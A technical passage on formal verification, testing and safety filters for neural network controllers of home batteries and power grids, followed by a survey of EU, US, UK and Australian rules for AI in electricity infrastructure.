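Constraints also do not correct an error in the reward. Suppose again that battery wear costs 25p per kilowatt-hour, the spread is 20p, and the reward leaves wear out. The filter cuts each battery from 5 kW to 2 kW, which protects the transformer, but the homes still lose 50p a day by storing 10 kWh. They would lose £1.25 without the filter, but the loss is smaller only because the filter happens to reduce charging.

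The designer could add a daily limit on the energy passing through each battery, or a minimum saving for each household. Such limits can be easier to set than extra reward terms, because a battery warranty may already state a limit in kilowatt-hours, whereas a penalty weight requires somebody to decide what wear costs in pence. But the designer must still know that wear matters and be able to measure it.

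Some harms don't violate network limits. An aggregator can hold back stored energy to keep the evening price high while every voltage and line current stays within its limits, so a filter that checks only those quantities would allow this.

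## Formal verification of trained controllers

In formal verification, engineers freeze a trained controller's weights and try to prove mathematically that it meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. This happens earlier than the checks made by a safety filter, which examines each action just before the equipment carries it out. A simulation of a million days checks only those days, but a proof covers every combination of readings in the range, including those nobody thought to test.

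### What a proof covers

A verification problem consists of a trained network, a range of inputs, and the outputs or grid states that must not occur. For the five homes, the range might be any other load from 5 to 15 kW and any spread from 0 to 60p, and the forbidden result is a transformer load above 20 kW. The verifier returns a proof that the limit holds across the range, a counterexample (an input in the range that breaks the limit), or no answer in the time available. If the policy had learned to maximise the reward with the 30p overload penalty, the verifier could return a counterexample with a 50p spread, even if such days almost never occurred in the test data.

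*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about one decision from proofs about a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follows from a starting point. A proof about one decision needs no model of what happens afterwards, but it can miss harm that builds up over several decisions. Suppose engineers prove that a home battery never discharges more than 1 kWh in an hour. A full 5 kWh battery could stay within that limit and still be empty after five hours, just before the evening peak. To rule this out, they need a proof about the trajectory, which requires a model of how each action changes the next state.

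### An example with an inaccurate meter

Suppose one controller sets the total charging on the five-home street by the rule

total charging = max(0, 20 − measured load) kW

The measured load is the homes' other consumption. It lies between 5 and 19 kW, and the meter can be wrong by up to 1 kW in either direction. This rule is close to the smallest possible neural network. It has one rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common type of neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

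The simplest way to bound the worst case is to find the maximum charging and the maximum load separately, then add them. Charging is highest, at 15 kW, when the measured load is 5 kW. The true load is highest, at 20 kW, when the meter reads 19 kW, which is 1 kW too low. The sum, 35 kW, is a valid upper bound, but the total power through the transformer can never reach it, because charging falls as the measured load rises.

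Treating charging and true load together gives the right answer. If the measured load is m and the meter error is e, charging is 20 − m and the true load is m + e. The total is 20 + e, which is at most 21 kW, so the rule can overload the transformer by 1 kW because of meter error alone. If the designer replaces 20 with 19 in the rule, the total becomes 19 + e, which is at most 20 kW. This proves that the total stays within the limit for every measured load and meter error in the stated ranges. The margin reduces charging by 1 kW, which is worth 20p in the cheap hour of an ordinary day.

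### Encoding a network exactly

Larger networks need a systematic method. One is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU neuron with output y and input z, where z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Four inequalities describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U × b, y ≤ z − L × (1 − b), where b is 0 or 1

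The inequalities force y to equal z when b = 1 and to equal zero when b = 0. Engineers encode every neuron this way, then use a solver to find the input that produces the largest violation. If the solver finishes, its answer is the exact worst case.

A network with 150 neurons has up to 2¹⁵⁰ on–off patterns. A solver can discard most of them in large groups, but computing time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Good bounds on z can reduce this time by showing that a neuron never switches. In the metering example, 20 − m is always between 1 and 15, so the neuron is always on and needs no b.

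### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation is faster but approximate. It passes the range of inputs through the network one layer at a time and calculates limits on each neuron's output. The simplest version records only the lowest and highest values, which gave 35 kW in the metering example. CROWN, a widely used method, instead encloses each output between two straight-line functions of the inputs. It would capture the fact that charging falls as load rises, and so give 21 kW directly. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs accumulate, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything.

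Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one. In the metering example, the simple version gives a worst total of 21 + w kW when each piece covers w kW of measured load. One piece of 14 kW gives 35 kW, two pieces give 28 kW, and fourteen give 22 kW. For the corrected rule the bound is 20 + w kW, which approaches 20 kW as the pieces shrink but never reaches it, so splitting alone cannot prove the limit. A designer who used 18 in the rule could complete the proof with fourteen pieces, but would lose another kilowatt of charging.

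Splitting also takes more computation as inputs are added, since halving the ranges of 20 inputs creates more than a million pieces. Modern verifiers therefore combine CROWN's lines with careful choices of what to split. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, bound-propagation tools consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew.

### Reachability analysis of controller and grid

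Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets includes a forbidden state, no trajectory from the starting set can reach one within the number of steps calculated.

Suppose a home battery starts with between 3 and 4 kWh and must keep 1 kWh in reserve. Each hour, its policy discharges half the energy above the reserve. The table compares the true range of stored energy with the range obtained by bounding the stored energy and the discharge separately.

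| Time | True range | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3–4 kWh | 3–4 kWh |
| After one hour | 2–2.5 kWh | 1.5–3 kWh |
| After two hours | 1.5–1.75 kWh | 0.5–2.75 kWh |

The battery never touches its reserve, but after two hours the separate bounds can no longer prove this. Marzari and colleagues describe a method by Everett and colleagues that uses linear bounds and combines the network and a model of its surroundings in one calculation. This makes the sets tighter, but they still loosen as the number of steps grows, and a day of five-minute decisions has 288 steps. With a Lyapunov or barrier function, engineers can avoid following the steps one by one, but if that function is itself a neural network, they have to verify it too.

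### Results for power-system networks

Most proofs about neural networks in power systems concern networks that imitate a conventional calculation. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) present what they believe is the first framework for verifying such networks. The networks they verify classify a grid's state as safe or unsafe, for example based on whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one of several lines.

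For a grid with 9 buses, the network had three layers of 50 neurons. Finding the region around a given state in which the classification cannot change took 5.5 seconds on average. Setting 80% of the weights to zero and retraining cut this to 0.3 seconds, while accuracy on test data fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. For a 162-bus grid with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had not returned an answer for the full network after 50 minutes. With 80% of the weights set to zero and a requirement that supply match demand, the solver took 22 to 30 seconds.

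These proofs establish how the network will classify a state, but that classification can be wrong. In the 9-bus case, the solver proved that the reduced network classifies the grid as safe whenever every input is below 32.7% of its maximum. Conventional calculations put the true boundary at 31.7%, so the proved region included some unsafe states. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 counterexamples to the training data, accuracy on unseen data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

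In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) measured how far testing underestimates the worst case. Their neural networks, with three layers of 50 neurons, predict the lowest-cost output of every generator from the demand at each bus. They tested seven grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The proved worst-case violations of generator and line limits were on average 6.7 times, and at most 32.7 times, the worst found in 100,000 samples. On a laptop, tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average and solving the optimisation programs took 1.4 minutes.

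The worst cases lay at the edge of the input range, which helps explain why sampling missed them. If a violation requires only ten loads to be in the outermost tenth of their ranges, each at a particular end, one random sample in ten billion will include it. Real loads tend to rise and fall together, so some of these extreme combinations may never occur. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from both ends of every load's range, the worst cases on three grids fell below 20% of their original values. They therefore suggest training a network on a wider range than it will be used on.

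One shortcut weakens the claim that these worst cases are exact. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed more than half of the neurons as always on or always off because those neurons had behaved that way in every sample. A neuron could still switch at a point in the range that they did not sample, so the true worst case could be larger.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) moved to larger grids, with 57 to 793 buses, and to the full equations for alternating current, which include voltage and reactive power. Their networks have three layers of 75 to 250 neurons. During training, they added a penalty based on CROWN's bound on the worst violation. After training, they used a more precise verifier to search for the lowest limit they could prove the violations would never exceed, with time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids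 and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

The table gives some of the results from both studies. Voltages are fractions of the nominal value.

| Network | Limit | Worst in samples | Proved worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, 57 buses | Line flow | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Venzke and colleagues, 118 buses | Line flow | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| Venzke and colleagues, 300 buses | Generator output | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |
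| Giraud and colleagues, 793 buses, ordinary training | Voltage | 0.01 | At most 53.0 |
| Giraud and colleagues, 793 buses, worst-case penalty | Voltage | 0.05 | At most 0.35 |

A violation of 53 times the nominal voltage is physically absurd, so that figure mostly reflects how loose the bound is. The penalty made the bound far tighter but increased training time by 42%. The new bound of 0.35 is still much too large for a grid that must stay within, for example, 5% of nominal voltage.

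Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify all the operating limits of such large networks. By "verify" they mean calculating a guaranteed bound on each violation, which proves that a limit holds only if the bound is zero. With the penalty, the bound was zero only for one network's line flows on the 57-bus grid and another's generator voltages on the 118-bus grid.

### Few proofs about learned policies

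Published proofs about trained reinforcement learning policies for power grids are hard to find. Marzari and colleagues name energy systems as an application, but the benchmarks in their July 2026 survey are aircraft tasks and small control problems such as balancing a pole. They report that no standard benchmarks exist for proofs about whole trajectories. The stability proofs for the voltage controllers described earlier rely on the form of the policy rather than on checking a trained network.

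One obstacle to verification is the calculation of the grid's voltages and line flows. Giraud and colleagues tested some networks that set only the generators and left this calculation to a separate program, which used repeated approximation. Their verifier could not trace bounds through that program, so it could prove nothing about line flows for these networks. A policy that sets battery power has the same problem.

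Policies with memory are also harder to verify, because they can respond differently to the same current reading depending on past ones. A proof therefore has to cover every internal state that a real history could produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses such policies. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) is closer to grid control, since switching lines is one of the actions in the RL2Grid benchmark.

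Neither obstacle applies to a simple version of the five-home problem. The transformer's load is the sum of the charging and the other load, which a mixed-integer program can include directly. The policy would have few inputs, and solvers handled networks with 150 neurons in minutes as early as 2020. A proof about one decision by a small battery policy therefore looks feasible, even if proofs about a whole day on a large network are not.

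### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the model of the grid it is based on. The 2020 study used a linear approximation that holds every voltage constant, so its results cannot rule out voltage problems. In the metering example, the proof assumes that the load stays the same after the reading. If somebody then switches on a 3 kW kettle, the corrected rule can still allow 23 kW.

Inputs may also fall outside the stated range. If the measured load is 20 kW, the corrected rule stops all charging, but the true load may be 21 kW. A neural network could keep charging, because the proof does not cover its behaviour there. The controller can check whether its readings are within the range and switch to a simple rule if they are not. However, a range wide enough to cover everything can include impossible situations. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added the requirement that supply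 match demand, the highest wind output that their 9-bus networks classified as safe fell from more than 97% of capacity to about 90%, closer to the true 92.5%.

A proof applies to one set of weights, so retraining the controller invalidates it. If a proof takes five minutes, engineers could run one every night on a controller that changes daily, like the one in the Indiana house, and keep the old version whenever the new version fails. A controller that learns continuously has no fixed version to check.

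Proving that interacting controllers are each safe may not prove that they are safe together, because each proof leaves out the charging that the other homes will add. Five separate filters could together allow an overload for the same reason. Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a cooperating team as a violation by at least one member, and they leave open when checking each member separately is enough.

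Finally, the stated property may omit something that matters. A controller that never charges the batteries passes the transformer test, and so does one that wears them out while staying within the transformer's limit. The networks in the study by Giraud and colleagues had to match the demand at each bus, but the proofs covered only voltages, line flows and generator output. On the 793-bus grid, the network with the worst-case penalty had much smaller proved violations than the network without it, but matched active demand at individual loads to only 84.9% on average, compared with 89.5%.

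### Comparison with simulation and statistical testing

Large-scale simulation can include much that proofs leave out, such as several interacting controllers, long trajectories and the full power-flow equations. It also gives an estimate of how often failures happen, whereas a proof only establishes whether a failure is possible, however rare.

About three million independent tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that failures occur in fewer than one case in a million. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis needed 0.22 seconds on average for a full power-flow and stability check on a 14-bus grid. At that speed, three million tests would take just over a week on one laptop, or less if split across many computers.

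However, the result holds only if the tests resemble real operation, including its rare price spikes. Average scores can also hide failures on rare but important states. On the 14-bus grid, the safety classifier was 99.8% accurate, but a classifier that labelled every state unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate.

For the inaccurate meter, testing would work almost as well as a proof, because trying a few hundred random errors between −1 and 1 kW would produce a total close to 21 kW. Proofs become more valuable as the number of inputs grows and random samples cover less of the range.

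Probabilistic verification accepts a small chance of error in return for speed. It can be used to map the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe region, while a probabilistic one found 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. For a battery policy, an engineer could use such a map to find the combinations of price and load at which overloads begin.

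Testing can also give a lower bound on the true worst case, and proof an upper bound. For the 793-bus network trained with the worst-case penalty, sampling found a voltage violation of 0.05, and the proof ruled out anything above 0.35. A targeted search for bad inputs could raise the lower bound, and more computing time might reduce the upper bound. Until the upper bound falls within the grid's tolerance, the operator would need a separate safeguard on voltage.

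## Rules and assurance for critical infrastructure

A network operator can ask for test results, a proof or a safety filter in a contract. Whether the law requires any of these depends on who runs the controller, what it is for and sometimes how much power it controls. The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act of 2024 sets strict duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, and REMIT, its regulation on wholesale energy markets, covers algorithmic trading. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia rely mostly on rules that apply whatever software a company uses.

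### When a controller is a safety component

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety, as well as components whose failure or malfunction endangers either.

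One new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A second overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A controller that charges batteries when electricity is cheap would normally be excluded, but the override would apply if its failure could injure somebody, for example by causing a fire in an overloaded transformer. Read literally, the override would not cover damage to the transformer alone, because it does not mention property.

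The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. A system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing damage or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only optimise efficiency or cost are excluded. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

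The draft adds the condition that the user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same system falls outside the category if a company without that designation uses it (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026). The draft guidelines are not binding, so a court could still apply the Act's wording on failure to a system that they would exclude.

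The word "malfunction" is hard to apply when a reward is misspecified. When the five-home controller overloads the transformer on a 50p day, it is doing exactly what it learned to do. It has therefore not malfunctioned if the standard is its code, but it has if the standard is the purpose its provider intended, which would not include overloading transformers. The second reading fits the Commission's statement that the high-risk rules should make systems "perform accurately and as intended", though neither text settles the matter.

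### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists systems that the draft guidelines would include or exclude. None of the electricity examples covers dispatch, battery control or voltage control. The table gives the closest electricity examples and one from road traffic.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
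| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning a control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several, and it does not act by itself |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |

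The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead market participants and affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect. A learned voltage controller is closer to the traffic-light example, because it changes the state of the infrastructure. The draft guidelines are not fully consistent on human involvement. They state that adding a human does not change a system's classification, but they exclude the outage warning partly because an operator decides how to respond.

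### High-risk duties and their start date

The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists the main duties as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping and quality management. The Act also requires human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For systems in critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

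These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private network operator could therefore install a voltage controller in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet these duties. It is debatable whether retraining that controller with a new reward would count as a significant design change.

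Developers also have few technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Until there is a harmonised standard for testing, the developer of a grid controller must decide how many simulated days are enough and what rate of voltage violations is acceptable.

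### Trading by algorithm

REMIT defines algorithmic trading as trading in wholesale energy products in which an algorithm sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Since 7 May 2024, companies that trade this way have had to notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency that coordinates energy regulators.

ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) classes trading with software bought from another company as algorithmic trading, however simple the software is. An aggregator therefore cannot avoid the duty to notify by buying its bidding system. Using a program that only suggests trades to a human trader is not algorithmic trading under the letter.

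The revised regulation also requires these companies to have effective risk controls. Their systems must be resilient, stay within trading limits and avoid sending erroneous orders, and the companies must test and monitor those systems. A regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategy, and that description might reveal what a learned policy maximises.

These controls are aimed at faulty or manipulative trading, and tacit collusion may be neither. REMIT's ban on fixing prices at an artificial level covers one person or several acting in collaboration, whereas tacit collusion involves no agreement. Competition law might go further. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports that the Commission, in its new guidelines, expects algorithms to lead to more findings of collective dominance, in which several firms together hold a dominant position. Those firms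 could in principle include battery owners who use the same software, as in the Australian bidding study. But dominance is not itself illegal, and the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors, so high prices alone would not count as abuse under them.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

US federal reliability standards apply to the bulk power system, which by law excludes local distribution. High-voltage grid operators must follow them whatever software they use, but the standards don't cover a transformer serving five homes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 2222 requires the wholesale markets that the commission regulates to admit groups of devices totalling as little as 100 kW, or 20 of the 5 kW batteries in the example.

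The same commission's rule against market manipulation requires proof of intent or recklessness. In the JP Morgan case, people designed the bids. If a learned policy found similar bids by trial and error, intent would be harder to prove, at least until the company noticed the behaviour and let it continue.

In the UK, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on AI in 2025 that describes good practice without adding licence conditions. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would place security duties on companies that can control at least 300 MW of load through smart appliances. The random-delay rule for car chargers limits sudden changes in demand and applies whether or not the charger uses AI.

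Australia's market rules prohibit false or misleading bids, and the Australian Energy Regulator has published a bulletin on automated bidding. Both concern the wholesale market, so neither covers a home battery that only responds to a retail tariff.

In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, including the UK's, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises operators to consider whether they need AI for the task, test it thoroughly, keep people responsible for oversight and have a safe fallback.

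### Three controllers under the rules

The table applies the EU rules to a home battery controller that minimises one household's bill, an aggregator's policy for 50,000 devices, and a network operator's policy for controlling voltage. The entries on the AI Act are interpretations, because the Commission has not published an example for any of the three.

| | Home battery | Aggregator's fleet | Network voltage control |
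|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties under the AI Act | No | Probably not | Possibly, depending on purpose and backup |
| REMIT duties on algorithmic trading | No | Yes, if software sets its wholesale orders | No |
| Cybersecurity duties | On the product | On the company, if large enough | On the company, if large enough |
| Main gap | Many homes charging together | How the fleet's power is divided between streets | A backup may not prevent every harm |

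A household is not a critical entity, and its battery controller does not place wholesale orders. The AI Act also covers safety components in certain regulated products, including radio equipment. However, the 2026 amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of radio interference, so a Wi-Fi connection does not make the controller high-risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to be secure from December 2027, but a secure controller can still charge its battery at the same time as neighbouring homes charge theirs.

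The European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they are configured to work together for a high-risk purpose. Five controllers that neighbours buy separately have no such common purpose, so each would be assessed alone even if together they put 35 kW on the transformer.

An aggregator's fleet of 50,000 devices with 5 kW batteries can draw 250 MW. A member state can designate the aggregator as critical, but the draft guidelines would still exclude a policy that only optimises costs. The Act's wording on failure might include such a policy if switching the whole fleet at once could cause a dangerous blackout.

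REMIT covers the part of the software that sets wholesale orders. If a separate policy decides which homes will supply the electricity the aggregator has sold, that policy falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading because it sets no orders, even though it determines which local transformers carry the load.

Size thresholds do not measure this risk either. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and assets above €10 million. A company with 30 staff and low turnover could control 250 MW without being covered. The 50,000 batteries would fall below the UK bill's 300 MW threshold, but the same number of 7 kW car chargers would total 350 MW and exceed it. Neither threshold depends on whether the devices are spread across a country or concentrated in one suburb.

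**Voltage control** is the most likely of the three to be high-risk, since overvoltage can damage equipment and the network operator may well be a critical entity. The classification also depends on the intended purpose. A provider could describe the same policy as protecting equipment or as reducing energy losses, and only the first description clearly makes it a safety component.

The draft guidelines also count conventional backup equipment that would prevent the damage as a reason against classifying the learned policy as high-risk. This is reasonable where the backup is independent and covers the same harm, but less so where it protects against overvoltage and not against overloaded lines. If the backup itself uses AI, it could be the safety component. For example, the filter for electric cars tested by Wang and colleagues uses a neural network to decide how far it may change each car's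 charging.

### Whether any rule checks the reward

The AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence that the reward matches the purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must document what it designed the system to optimise and how much each parameter matters. It must also test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds set in advance. For the five homes, the documentation would include the 30p overload penalty, so an inspector could ask what happens when the spread is 50p.

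However, the provider chooses the measures, and testing the controller on its own reward would not reveal the overload. The required risk management also covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, so a reward that leads the controller to wear out batteries or raise bills could pass without anyone examining those effects.

The other rules are less directly relevant. REMIT requires tests of the trading system, and the cybersecurity laws concern attacks and outages. The December 2025 guidance recommends testing and oversight, and the Australian bulletin recommends logs. None of these rules expressly requires a company to compare the reward with separately measured outcomes. Requiring companies to test with at least one measure that is not part of the reward would be a modest addition.

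### The case for and against stricter rules

In its response to the Commission's consultation, Eurelectric (2025), which represents European electricity companies, asked for the high-risk category to cover only AI that directly affects safety components. It warned that a broad definition would have unintended consequences, including more compliance work.

A good technical argument on the same side is that grid codes already specify how connected equipment must respond to changes in voltage and frequency, and fuses and relays disconnect equipment during faults whatever software controls it. A law on AI might miss the simple timers that caused the midnight rise in car charging in San Diego, but rules about physical behaviour cover them. Serious reward hacking has rarely been reported on real grids, so regulators have little evidence of harm that existing equipment would not prevent. A critical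 entity can also require compliance with the AI Act's standards in its purchasing contracts, even when the Act does not apply.

But protection equipment prevents only some of the harm. A blown fuse protects the transformer by cutting off power to the street. Many fuses are sized for faults, so a moderate overload can heat and age a transformer for hours without blowing one. Relays don't respond to worn-out batteries, cold houses or evening prices that are too high.

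Scale is the strongest reason for additional rules. If the 50,000 batteries are connected five to a transformer, one mistake in the aggregator's reward could overload 10,000 transformers in the same hour. Engineers know how to repair a local overload, but no network operator has the crews to repair 10,000 at once. Staged deployment would limit the damage, but none of these rules expressly requires it for such a fleet.

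A rule aimed at this problem could limit how much load one company may switch at once on each part of the network, and require it to record the resulting loads. The rule would not need to mention AI, because it would cover learned policies, conventional optimisers and timers. The main cost would be measurement, because many network operators do not monitor every local transformer, and the limit would be hard to enforce without that data.
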